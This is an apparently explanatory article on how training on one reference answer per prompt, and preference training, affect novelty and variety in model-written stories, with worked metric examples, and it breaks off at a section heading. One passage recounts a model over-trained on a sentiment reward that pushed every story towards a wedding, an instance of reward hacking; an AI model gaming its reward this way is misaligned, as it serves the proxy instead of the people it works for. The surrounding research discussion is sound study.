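# Training on one reference answer per prompt: effects on novelty and variety in creative writing

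## How models are taught to write, and how novelty and variety are measured

Single-reference training teaches a language model to follow instructions from examples that pair each prompt with exactly one answer. This is enough for a question such as the capital of France, but a request for a story has many good answers, and the training data contain only one of them. The effect of learning from that one answer matters because chat models have tended towards mode collapse, which means repeatedly giving nearly the same answer when many good ones exist. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) reports that when GPT-4o and the Claude 3 models, all since replaced, each answered the same prompt ten times, on average fewer than three of the ten answers differed in substance.

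### From base model to chat model

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next; software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A base model has learned only to make these predictions, mostly from web text. Given the line "write a short story about a lost key", it may produce a story, but it may instead produce nine more writing exercises, because web pages also contain lists of exercises. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a real example. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline for gambling regulation and the place of 2009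 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. The standard recipe dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Its first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, and the SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. Open-ended writing was a major use of the model. Of the customer prompts that the contractors sorted by type, 45.6% were requests to generate text, and one of the sample prompts asks for a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach.

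Suppose the contractor who gets the lost-key prompt writes about a girl named Mara who finds her key under the doormat. That story is the demonstration, or reference answer. SFT raises the probability of each of its tokens, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Nothing in the data separates what the prompt required (a lost key) from what the contractor happened to choose (Mara, the doormat).

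In the next stage, preference training, people judge answers instead of writing them. In InstructGPT's version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to a prompt. Ranking nine stories yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse story. A second model, the reward model, learns from these pairs to score answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, keeps the language model close to the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in May 2023, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Lambert also describes a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks whose answers a program can check, which do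 not include writing short stories.

According to Lambert, SFT trains a model token by token towards a particular text, while RLHF trains it on whole responses and also gives it examples of what to avoid. In the lost-key example, a demonstration gives the model Mara and the mat to copy, whereas a ranking records only that a reader put one story above another.

### Sampling and temperature

A trained model yields probabilities, not a story, and somebody has to decide how to draw from them. Always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) gives the same story every time. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the temperature, t, sharpens or flattens those probabilities first. If zᵢ is the raw score that the network computes for token i, then

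pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/t)

After "the key lay under the", a model writing a story might give the next word a probability of 0.70 for *mat*, 0.20 for *snow* and 0.10 for *piano* at temperature t = 1. These become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at t = 0.5, and 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at t = 2. The order of the three words never changes. A high temperature makes *piano* more likely, but it also flattens the probabilities at every other step of the story, including the steps where only one word makes sense.

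Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, tested the idea that temperature controls creativity, as people often say it does. Using Llama 2-Chat 70B and the prompt "Write a story.", they generated 100 stories at each of seven temperatures between almost 0 and 2, and had 36 people rate a separate batch of 31. Rated novelty rose weakly with temperature, and the stories became somewhat harder to follow. On a numerical measure of meaning, high-temperature stories were mostly no further from the greedy story than low-temperature ones. The study used one prompt and a model that had already been through preference training, so it doesn't show what temperature does for a base model.

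In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) had a small model finish a story about a fire next door. At temperature 0.25, four of five endings read "It was a fire." At 1.1 the endings varied, but one was "Before the fire was put out it was a fire." Tevet and Berant concluded that settings like temperature mostly change a text's form rather than its content.

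### Quality, novelty and two kinds of diversity

*One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) separately defines quality, diversity and novelty, which people often confuse. Quality is the average usefulness of an answer to its prompt. Diversity is the average dissimilarity between two answers drawn independently for the same prompt. Novelty is the average distance from an answer to the nearest member of a set of reference answers, so unlike diversity, it can be measured for a single answer.

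Novelty also depends on the reference set. Chen and colleagues measure it against conventional model output, and Peeperkorn and colleagues asked their raters to compare each story with the one generated by greedy decoding. A story that is novel by either measure may still be familiar to someone who reads short fiction.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured diversity in two ways. Per-prompt diversity is the diversity of the 16 answers to one prompt, averaged over all prompts. Across-prompt diversity is the diversity of a set containing one answer to each prompt.

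A model asked five times for the lost-key story might write each time about a gravedigger in a town that buries its dead with their house keys, who finds one coffin locked from the inside. Few readers will have met the idea, so the story is novel, but the set has no variety. A second model might write about a boy with the key to a secret garden, a wife who finds a hotel key in her husband's coat, a commuter locked out in the rain, a pirate's chest and a grandmother's diary. These stories differ widely but are all clichés, so the set is diverse without being novel. A third model might change the plot on every request but always name the heroine Elena and end at sunset, whether the prompt asks for a story about a key, a train or a wedding. Repeating these details across prompts lowers the model's across-prompt diversity. A researcher who studied only the lost-key prompt could wrongly conclude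 that the prompt caused the repetition.

Invention means content that neither the prompt nor known fact supplies. Mara and her doormat are both inventions, though neither is novel. Readers of fiction want invention, but in a factual reply it is fabrication, because it is presented as fact to a user who wanted facts. Ouyang and colleagues measured fabrication on tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only what is in the input, a standard that nearly every sentence of a good short story would fail. They found made-up material in 21% of InstructGPT's answers, against 41% for GPT-3, the model it came from.

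### Measures of wording

Dialogue researchers were struggling with dull replies such as "I don't know" when, in 2016, they took up the measure now known as distinct-n. It divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n words) in a set of answers by the total number of n-grams. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, showed that it penalises long texts, because every further word adds to the total while unused words become scarcer. Their expectation-adjusted version, EAD, divides the number of different tokens, N, by the number to expect if someone drew C tokens at random from a vocabulary of V:

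EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Across ten dialogue systems, the adjustment raised the rank correlation with human ratings of diversity from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. The adjustment wrongly assumes that all words are equally common, and Liu and colleagues found that EAD still fell as Twitter texts got longer.

Self-BLEU applies BLEU, an n-gram overlap score from machine translation, between answers in the same set. A high Self-BLEU means low diversity. It works well for detecting answers that reuse each other's phrases but, like distinct-n, does not measure what the phrases mean.

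### Measures of meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Kirk and colleagues embed each answer with a model called Sentence-BERT and subtract the average similarity between pairs of answers from 1. This measure, mean pairwise distance, is popular, but Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) advise against it in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They separate variety (how many categories a collection spans), balance (how evenly the items fill them) and disparity (how far apart the categories lie). They built collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying one of these properties at a time, and checked which measures ranked the collections correctly. The best, graph entropy, reached an average rank correlation of 0.88. Mean pairwise distance did much worse, although its results varied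 with the embedding model. All the items were single sentences, so the measures might rank differently for whole stories.

Kirk and colleagues also measure diversity with natural language inference, in which a model labels one sentence as implying another, contradicting it, or neither. More contradictions and fewer implications give a higher diversity score. This works well for opinions or factual claims but less well for fiction, since "the key lay under the mat" and "the lake froze in November" neither contradict nor imply each other, even if they come from very different stories. The method also compares sentences sampled from the answers, not complete answers, so it doesn't measure plot structure.

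The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, estimates the effective number of different items in a set. It is simple enough to work by hand on three one-sentence stories:

- A: Mara lost her key and found it under the mat.
- B: A missing key turned up beneath Tom's doormat.
- C: The key sank, and the lake locked itself for winter.

The user first picks a similarity function. Let it be 1 for two stories with the same plot and 0 otherwise, so that A and B count as identical and C stands alone. Write the similarities as a three-by-three matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), divide every entry by 3, the number of stories, and find the eigenvalues. With similarities of only 0 and 1, each plot contributes one eigenvalue equal to its share of the set, which gives 2/3 and 1/3, and the remaining eigenvalue is 0. The score is the exponential of their Shannon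 entropy:

exp(−2/3 × ln 2/3 − 1/3 × ln 1/3) = exp(0.637) ≈ 1.89

The three stories have a Vendi score of 1.89, meaning they are as varied as 1.89 completely different stories. The score is slightly below 2, the number of plots, because two of the three stories share a plot. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the formula by adding a setting that controls how much weight common items get. At one extreme the example scores 2, which is the number of plots, and at the other it scores 1.5, which is more sensitive to duplicates.

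The Vendi score depends heavily on the similarity function. If a finer function rates the similarity of A and B at 0.8, because different people lose the key, the score of the same three stories rises to 2.35. Friedman and Dieng see this free choice of function as a strength because it lets users specify the kind of diversity they care about, but it means that two published scores are comparable only if they use the same function. The score also needs a separate measure of quality, because three unrelated strings of gibberish would get the maximum score of 3.

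NoveltyBench counts distinct answers. Zhang and colleagues treat two answers as the same if a user who had seen one would gain little from the other, so two stories with identical plots but different character names count as one. A and B fall into one class and C into another, for a count of 2. For large numbers of answers, a classifier does the sorting. It agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs, which is accurate enough to detect large gaps between models but unreliable for small ones.

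NoveltyBench's count measures the diversity of a model's answers to each prompt, not their novelty, so ten different clichés would get full marks. A high count also doesn't imply good writing. The very small Llama 3.2 1B had the highest count, with 6.74 distinct answers in ten, but it got 2.81 out of 10 on a companion score that also weighs quality, below GPT-4o's 3.27.

### Varied wording, uniform content

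Now replace the frozen lake with a fourth story, D: "Nobody could find Ana's key until someone lifted the rug outside."

| Set | Different words / all words | Vendi score by plot | Distinct plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 23/28 = 0.82 | 1.89 | 2 |
| A, B, D | 26/29 = 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |

The set now has more varied wording but has lost its only other plot. (On texts this short, the length adjustment in EAD makes no visible difference.) The same event, such as putting a key under a mat, can be described in many ways. Tevet and Berant note that it is easy to vary form without changing content, but almost impossible to vary content without changing form. A low distinct-n score is therefore decent evidence that a model repeats itself, but a high score is weak evidence that it does not.

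They also found that distinct-n, a measure based on word counts, detects diversity less well than Sentence-BERT or human raters. Crowd workers wrote five answers to a prompt, making them as different as possible, then rephrased one of them five times. With the best possible cut-off, distinct-n told the two kinds of set apart 77% of the time for story endings and 67% for dialogue replies, where guessing would give 50%. Sentence-BERT scored 90% and 79%, and human ratings of diversity scored 95% and 81%. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) likewise found low agreement between form-based and content-based measures, and warns that a random collection of sentences can look diverse on both.

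Quality and novelty are also hard to score automatically. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected human ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by language models. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings lay between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index, which scores how little a text derives from existing writing, correlated with rated creativity at 0.07. A language model judge did no better. It gave every machine-written story full marks for creativity and rated those stories well above the human ones for novelty (4.90 against 4.20 out of 5), while human raters found no significant difference in novelty. These results are strong evidence against grading single stories by machine. They are weaker evidence about measures of diversity, because Tutone and colleagues applied their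 embedding measure to the sentences within one story rather than to a set of stories written for the same prompt.

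## Before 2022: what one reference answer per prompt can teach

Researchers faced the problem of learning an open-ended task from single answers well before chat models existed. Around 2015, several groups began building dialogue systems from sequence-to-sequence models, neural networks that read one text and produce another. These networks had done well at machine translation, and the dialogue data took the same form, with one output for each input. Zhao and Kawahara (2020), in *Multi-Referenced Training for Dialogue Response Generation*, explain why this form suits dialogue poorly. Japanese translations of "I like cheese" overlap heavily in words and meaning, while good replies to it can differ as much as "Me too", "I find it disgusting" and "What type of cheese?" Dialogue researchers call this the one-to-many problem.

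### Dull replies and the search for the likeliest one

In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues trained a model on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. The model's top-ranked answer to "What is your name?" was "I don't know", well ahead of "My name is Robert". The phrase "I don't know" occurs in 0.45% of the training lines, yet it and three similar phrases made up 32% of the model's replies.

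Li and colleagues blamed the objective, which was the probability of the reply given the message, because it favours replies that suit almost any message. They proposed to score a reply T to a message S by mutual information instead:

score(T) = log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

Here p(T) is the reply's probability regardless of the message, and λ sets the size of the penalty. "I don't know" is common after all kinds of messages, so it is penalised more than "My name is Robert". By Bayes' theorem, (1 − λ) log p(T | S) + λ log p(S | T) gives the same ranking, so the score favours replies from which one could guess the message. On Twitter conversations, the new score raised distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270, and human judges preferred its replies to the baseline's. But Li and colleagues used it only to choose replies, and trained the model in the usual way. The score also did not always increase variety.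 When Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020) tried it in *SMRT Chatbots* on everyday conversations written for learners of English, distinct-2 fell from 0.116 to 0.101.

Much of the dullness may have come from how replies were chosen, which is a separate step from learning them. Li and colleagues used beam search, which looks for a highly probable complete reply by keeping the most probable partial replies (here, 200) at each word. Suppose 90% of people answer "What is your name?" with a name, spread evenly over 1,000 names, and 10% say "I don't know". A model that has learned these proportions perfectly gives "I don't know" a probability of 10% and each name 0.09%. A search for the most probable reply would always return "I don't know", while random sampling would return a name 90% of the time.

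In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott, Auli and colleagues tested for this effect by picking ten words in the training translations, replacing every occurrence with one of two substitutes at a fixed rate, and training a new model. In random samples from the model, the substitutes appeared at close to the rate in the data, while beam search exaggerated whichever was more common. Ott and colleagues also collected ten human translations for each of 500 sentences. Two human translations of the same English sentence into French had an average BLEU overlap of 44.5, compared with 28.6 for two samples from the model. Although the model had seen mostly one translation per sentence, its samples varied more than the human translations. Chatbots may differ, since *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) connects their dullness to the opposite fault, over-confident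 probabilities.

In *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) made translation resemble dialogue by shuffling the target sentences in an English–German dataset, so that a source sentence could go with any target. With all the pairs shuffled, the output shrank from 99% of the reference length to 74% and used a much narrower range of words. With half of them shuffled, it still had 97% of the reference length. Having many valid outputs per input can therefore produce dull text, but Wei and colleagues also searched for the most probable output, so their experiment cannot separate what the model learned from the effect of that search.

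### Data with more than one reference

Stories are more open-ended than small talk. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) built the WritingPrompts dataset from three years of a Reddit forum where users post premises and others reply with stories. It contains 303,358 stories, averaging 734 words. A premise can attract several stories, so the dataset preserves some of the variety that single-reference data leave out. Fan and colleagues trained models on pairs of premises and stories, but did not compare training on one story per premise with training on several.

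Fan and colleagues also found that beam search gave short, generic text, so they sampled each word from the ten most probable instead. Even so, a companion model that wrote premises began many of them with "the man". In 500 generated stories of 150 words, the longest word sequence shared with the training stories averaged 8.9 words. The model was therefore not copying stories wholesale, but it may still have reused stock plots. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See, Pappu and colleagues, 2019) found that OpenAI's GPT-2, which was pretrained on far more text, used more unusual words than Fan and colleagues' model but was just as repetitive and under-diverse when the decoding method aimed for the likeliest text.

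Dialogue researchers first added references to grade models. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a caller who reports a break-in to the emergency services. The dataset's reply is "When was this break-in?", and "Was anything stolen?" would score badly against it though it is just as good. Gupta and colleagues had crowd workers write four more replies at each of 6,740 points in 1,000 test conversations. Against the single original reference, three of four models scored higher on BLEU than human replies. Against several references, the human replies scored 0.164 and the best model 0.106. The rank correlation between BLEU and human quality ratings rose from 0.03 to 0.21, which is still low. The benefit of adding references levelled off at four to eight references.

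Those numbers apply to short replies, and even for short replies the right number of references depends on the prompt. Gupta and colleagues note that "Would you like to dance?" allows fewer answers than "What did you do yesterday?" For *Towards Exploiting Background Knowledge for Building Conversation Systems* (2018), crowd workers tried to write three replies to every test message. They produced more than one for 78% of the messages, and some factual questions had only one suitable answer.

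Two groups then trained on several references per prompt. Khayrallah and Sedoc used a paraphrasing model to reword each reply on every pass through the data. This raised distinct-2 from 0.116 to 0.174, compared with 0.389 for human replies, and people preferred the new model's replies to the baseline's by 43.5% to 35.8%. Khayrallah and Sedoc point out that paraphrases vary the form of a reply but cannot supply the other things a person might have said.

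Zhao and Kawahara replaced each human reply with up to 100 replies sampled from GPT-2. Their small model's perplexity, which is lower when a model gives real test replies more probability, fell from 29.0 with one human reference to 23.1 with five generated ones and 20.9 with 100. Human raters' average score for sensible and specific replies rose from 59.75% to 67.75%. These results are weaker evidence against single references than they seem, because GPT-2 had itself learned to produce usefully varied replies from pretraining and only two passes of fine-tuning on the original data, which had one reply per context. The gains suggest that the small model could not learn that variety from the data by itself, rather than that the data lacked it.

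*Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering* (2019) reports gains from the reverse approach, deleting the most open-ended inputs from the training data. In creative writing, where most prompts are open-ended, this would remove most of the training data.

### Cross-entropy and forward KL divergence

Some mathematics shows what a single reference can teach in principle. Let q(y | x) be the probability that a randomly chosen demonstrator answers prompt x with y, and let p_θ(y | x) be the probability from a model with parameters θ. SFT minimises the cross-entropy, averaged over prompts:

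L(θ) = E_x Σ_y q(y | x) [−log p_θ(y | x)]

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so training token by token minimises the same quantity. Adding and subtracting log q(y | x) inside the brackets splits the loss in two:

L(θ) = E_x [ H(q(· | x)) + KL(q(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x)) ]

The first term, H(q) = −Σ q log q, is the entropy of the demonstrators' answers, which measures how unpredictable they are. The second term, KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q log(q/p), is the KL divergence from section 1, called "forward" because the demonstrators' distribution comes first. Training the model cannot change the entropy, so minimising cross-entropy means minimising forward KL. Forward KL is zero when the model's probabilities equal the demonstrators' and positive otherwise. Because it is weighted by q, it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that some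 demonstrator would write. The ideal result of SFT is therefore the demonstrators' whole distribution, including its rare answers.

Real data contain one answer, yᵢ, for each prompt xᵢ. Zhao and Kawahara derive the same KL objective and argue that single references spoil it: for any one context, the data put all the probability on one reply, and training pulls the model towards that. This is correct for a prompt in isolation. But the writer's answer is a random draw from q, and averaging over the draws that could have occurred gives

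E[−log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)] = Σ_y q(y | xᵢ) [−log p_θ(y | xᵢ)]

The right-hand side is the full loss for that prompt, so the loss on one random answer is an unbiased estimate of it, and the gradient is unbiased too. With unlimited prompts the errors average out, and a model that generalises across prompts learns the right spread of answers even though it never sees two answers to the same prompt. Wei and colleagues relied on this when they shuffled their translations, noting that one random target per source was enough to create a distribution with many plausible targets.

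Extra answers per prompt reduce the noise without changing what the model is learning. For N prompts with K answers each, the variance of the estimated loss is

σ²_prompts / N + σ²_answers / (NK)

where the two σ² terms measure how much the loss varies between prompts and between answers to the same prompt. For a fixed total of B = NK demonstrations this equals (K σ²_prompts + σ²_answers) / B, which is smallest at K = 1. If new prompts cost nothing, 10,000 stories for 10,000 prompts give a more precise estimate than ten stories for each of 1,000.

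The argument assumes that the model's parameters do not depend on which answers the writers gave. Repeated passes over the same data break this assumption. A model large enough to treat every prompt separately can reduce −log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) to zero by giving yᵢ a probability of 1, which leaves no probability for any other answer. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a mild form of this in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Ordinary cross-entropy training made the model assign high probabilities to texts that it was otherwise uncertain about. A model trained on another model's full probabilities stayed uncertain about such texts and did not memorise them.

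Experiments also support the optimistic half of the theory. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures variety by the chance that two responses to the same prompt are identical, or by their expected similarity. Some models began with too little variety and others with too much, and in every experiment more fine-tuning data moved their variety towards that of the target data.

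Entropy can fall during SFT even if the model has not memorised its training answers. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that entropy fell during SFT in OLMo 2 models of different sizes, even though forward KL tends to raise it. A base model gives some probability to answers that are not stories, and removing these lowers entropy without losing any plots.

### Ten possible endings

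Take 1,000 similar prompts for a story about a lost key, with one demonstration each, and suppose that every story ends in one of ten ways. If writers choose evenly among the endings, the entropy is ln 10 = 2.30 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Its exponential is the effective number of endings, as in the Vendi score, and here it is 10. If 90% of writers choose the same ending and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, then

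H = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln(0.1/9) ≈ 0.095 + 0.450 ≈ 0.55 nats

which is about 1.7 effective endings.

A model that treats the prompts alike fits one set of ten probabilities, and its loss is lowest when these match each ending's share of the data. If writers choose each ending equally often, each appears about 100 times, usually give or take ten or so, and the model learns a probability near 10% for each. With only 20 prompts, on average 1.2 of the ten endings would never appear, and the model could not learn them from these data.

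A model that memorises becomes nearly certain of one ending for each of the 1,000 prompts. Suppose it gives the ending it saw a probability of 99% and divides the rest evenly among the other nine. Its training loss is 0.01 nats, compared with 2.30 for the model that generalises. If a second group of writers answers the same prompts, the memorising model's loss on their endings is 6.12 nats, while the other model's stays at 2.30.

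The table gives the effective number of endings for models that generalise or memorise perfectly. In the last row, a single model replaces the writers and always uses its most likely ending, which is the same for all these prompts.

| Source of the demonstrations | Trained model | Many samples for one prompt | One sample for each of the 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers who choose evenly | Generalises | 10 | 10 |
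| Writers who choose evenly | Memorises | 1 | 10 |
| Writers of whom 90% agree | Generalises | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Writers of whom 90% agree | Memorises | 1 | 1.7 |
| One model, likeliest ending | Either | 1 | 1 |

### Telling the causes apart

Training on too few prompts, or making too many passes over them, can produce the second row, where answers still vary across prompts but no longer vary for each prompt. Something similar can happen on new inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained an image classifier on pictures labelled as animals or objects, with 30% of the cats mislabelled as objects. The classifier fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and then labelled roughly 30% of new cats as objects. It reproduced the proportions in its training data across pictures, but gave each picture one fixed label. A story model that behaved like this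 would look varied to anyone who read one story per prompt. The signs of memorisation are a high loss on second answers to the training prompts, and variety that returns with more prompts or fewer passes. Using new targets on each pass, as in Khayrallah and Sedoc's paraphrasing, should also help.

The third row shows the effect of demonstrators who write alike. Two samples from that model have the same ending 81% of the time, but so do answers by two of the writers, so the model has made no error. Training on more prompts answered by the same writers would only make it match them more accurately. Detecting this cause requires measuring how much the writers vary, which takes several human answers to at least some prompts. Without those answers, a model that has lost variety can't be distinguished from one that learned from uniform writers.

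References written by one model can be narrower still. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (Zhou, Gu and Neubig, 2019) separated this effect from that of having a single reference. The study took English sentences with human translations into German, Spanish and French, and measured how uncertain the translated word was, given the English word. The uncertainty was 3.67 with all three translations in the data, and 3.30 with one picked at random for each sentence. It fell to 2.64 when a model trained on all three languages supplied the one translation, lower than for human translations into any one of the languages (2.81 to 3.12). The randomly picked and model-written datasets both had one translation per sentence, so the difference between them comes from who wrote the translations. The measure covers words, not plots.

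Part of that loss depends on how the model produces its references. Searching for the most likely translation discards variety that sampling would keep. Sampling at a low temperature also reduces variety. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, an ending with a 90% share rises to 99.9%. When Zhao and Kawahara replaced each human reply with a single reply sampled from GPT-2, perplexity on human test replies worsened from 29.0 to 35.1, although an automatic judge rated the new model's replies higher. If researchers find little variety after SFT on one model-written story per prompt, they therefore cannot attribute it to the single reference until they have repeated the training with one human-written story per prompt, drawn from many different writers.

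## 2022 to 2024: the first comparisons of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

By 2022, anyone with an OpenAI account could give the same prompt to davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, and to text-davinci-002, a newer model post-trained to follow instructions. The newer model's answers were more useful but much more like one another. OpenAI had trained it with supervised fine-tuning, but people who noticed the similarity tended to blame RLHF because they believed OpenAI had used that instead.

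### A supervised model mistaken for an RLHF model

The best-known account of the problem is *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture who writes as janus. Janus repeatedly asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1. Nearly all the answers said that the question has no single answer, and the model often gave its next token a probability above 99%. Janus then rewrote parts of an answer and let the model continue from there. After one edit, which said that believers in bugs mistake shadows for substance, the model still ended with the same sentence as before, word for word.

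Janus also asked both models for a random integer between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight skew towards 42, while text-davinci-002 was strongly skewed towards 97. Small changes to the prompt usually didn't change the most likely number. A completely different prompt often did, but the model still gave the new number a probability of between about 10% and 70%. The model could still produce a nearly even spread in some contexts, such as when janus had it imitate a Python program that prints a random number.

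Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. At 1.4 the answers about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they became nonsense without first becoming more varied. The two models also ranked the numbers in unrelated orders. A change of temperature could not explain this, because temperature never changes the ranking of the options.

In one example, Janus asked text-davinci-002 to continue a comic first-person story, in the style of the web forum 4chan, about a lawyer hired by Google's chatbot LaMDA. The model's continuations kept having the narrator walk out soon after the story began. Probably few training demonstrations resembled this prompt, so the model had probably not just memorised an ending. Janus found that questions and instructions were the most likely to produce near-identical answers, though some other prompts still gave varied ones.

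The post also repeats an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Researchers there had trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its continuations of fiction prompts all led to a wedding party. At least once, the model ended the story it had been given, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. The training used reinforcement learning, but the reward came from a sentiment model rather than from people's judgements of stories.

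Later in November 2022, janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, which reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002. The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI had described RLHF as the technique behind the InstructGPT models when it announced that they were now the default on its platform. A side note in the announcement said that the deployed versions used a "similar but slightly different" method. OpenAI later explained that this method was supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model-written answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, published by Scale, a company that supplies training data, also describes text-davinci-002 as a supervised model and its successor, text-davinci-003, as an RLHF model.

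Selecting demonstrations by rating can narrow a model even when it is trained with the ordinary supervised loss. Suppose a model uses ten endings for the lost-key story equally often, and raters give full marks to 20% of the stories that end in a reunion but only 5% of the others. Reunions then make up 31% of the stories with full marks. If each new model is trained on the stories with full marks and reproduces their proportions exactly, the same rating standard raises the share of reunions to 64% in the second round and 88% in the third. The effective number of endings falls from 10 to 8.5, then 4.2, then 1.9.

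The number of such rounds before text-davinci-002 is not public. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, said that the rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. A commenter on the correction pointed out that some of those earlier models may have been through RLHF, in which case SFT would have copied tendencies that RLHF had created. The episode therefore shows that a supervised model can have very little variety, but it does not rule out RLHF as the cause. It also does not show that having one reference per prompt was the cause, because the selection of references could have had the same effect.

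### Repeating the test on an RLHF model

In early 2023, other researchers at Conjecture ran the random-number test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and did not find the strong preference for 97. They measured the entropy of the models' choices on four prompts, two of them from janus's post. The base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the two post-trained models. They first used davinci as the base model, and on one prompt it had by far the lowest entropy of the three. Readers pointed out that both post-trained models came from a different base model, code-davinci-002. When the researchers used that model instead, no prompt gave such an extreme result, but the overall conclusion stayed the same.

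They also gave the lawyer story to davinci, at a temperature of 0.3. The opening did not mention leaving, yet in six of the ten continuations somebody left, usually the narrator. Three others got stuck in loops. The prompt, rather than post-training, may therefore partly explain the early exits, although such a low temperature would also have reduced the variety.

These tests are good evidence against the claim that RLHF always makes a model's next-token probabilities more concentrated than SFT does. They could not isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI's models may have differed in their data as well as their training method. OpenAI also revealed the probabilities of only the most likely tokens, so the entropies were partly estimates. However, in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4, published soon afterwards, the model's probabilities on test questions were more concentrated after post-training.

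The tests are much weaker evidence about stories. A random number is a single token, so the entropy of that token captures all the variety in the answer. A story has hundreds of tokens, and its total entropy is the sum of the entropies at each step, averaged over the texts that could have come before. For example, a 400-token story with an average of 1.5 nats per token has 600 nats in total, and an even choice among ten endings accounts for only 2.3 of them. If the model always used the same ending but otherwise varied as much as before, the average would fall from 1.500 to 1.494 nats per token. That drop is too small to see in a graph of token entropy, even though readers would notice that every story ended the same way.

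Some users reported a loss of variety that the number test had not detected. One, who had spent hours asking both models for Japanese-style verse, found that text-davinci-002 readily varied its subjects and forms, while text-davinci-003 wrote poems like greeting cards. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) offers more systematic evidence from fiction. It analyses the kind of author suggested by the narration of each of 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, and reports that mode collapse increased with successive versions of GPT-3. But the versions differed in several ways, so this result cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT or new data.

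### A comparison under known conditions

Kirk and colleagues could separate these effects better because they knew how each model had been trained. They first fine-tuned their main model, Meta's LLaMA 7B, to summarise Reddit posts, making one pass through about 120,000 posts with one summary each. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 pairs of summaries in which a person had chosen the better one.

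They used this reward model in two ways. The first was RLHF with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT also used. For a post x and a summary y, the reward was

R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β KL(π_RL(y | x) ‖ π_SFT(y | x))

Here RM is the reward model's score, π_RL is the model being trained, π_SFT is the SFT model it started from, and β, the weight of the penalty, is 0.05. Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to write any of ten summaries. Always writing the same one would incur a penalty of 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12 points, so it would increase the reward after the penalty whenever that summary scored over 0.12 points above the average of the ten.

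The second way was best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries at a temperature of 0.7 and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This uses the same reward model as RLHF but does not train the language model further, so the reward model alone cannot explain a difference between best-of-16 and RLHF.

Kirk and colleagues' second task was instruction following, for which they used models from AlpacaFarm, a public research project that had also started from LLaMA 7B. The SFT model was trained on demonstrations from text-davinci-003. People then compared pairs of its answers to provide the preference data.

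### RLHF generalised better

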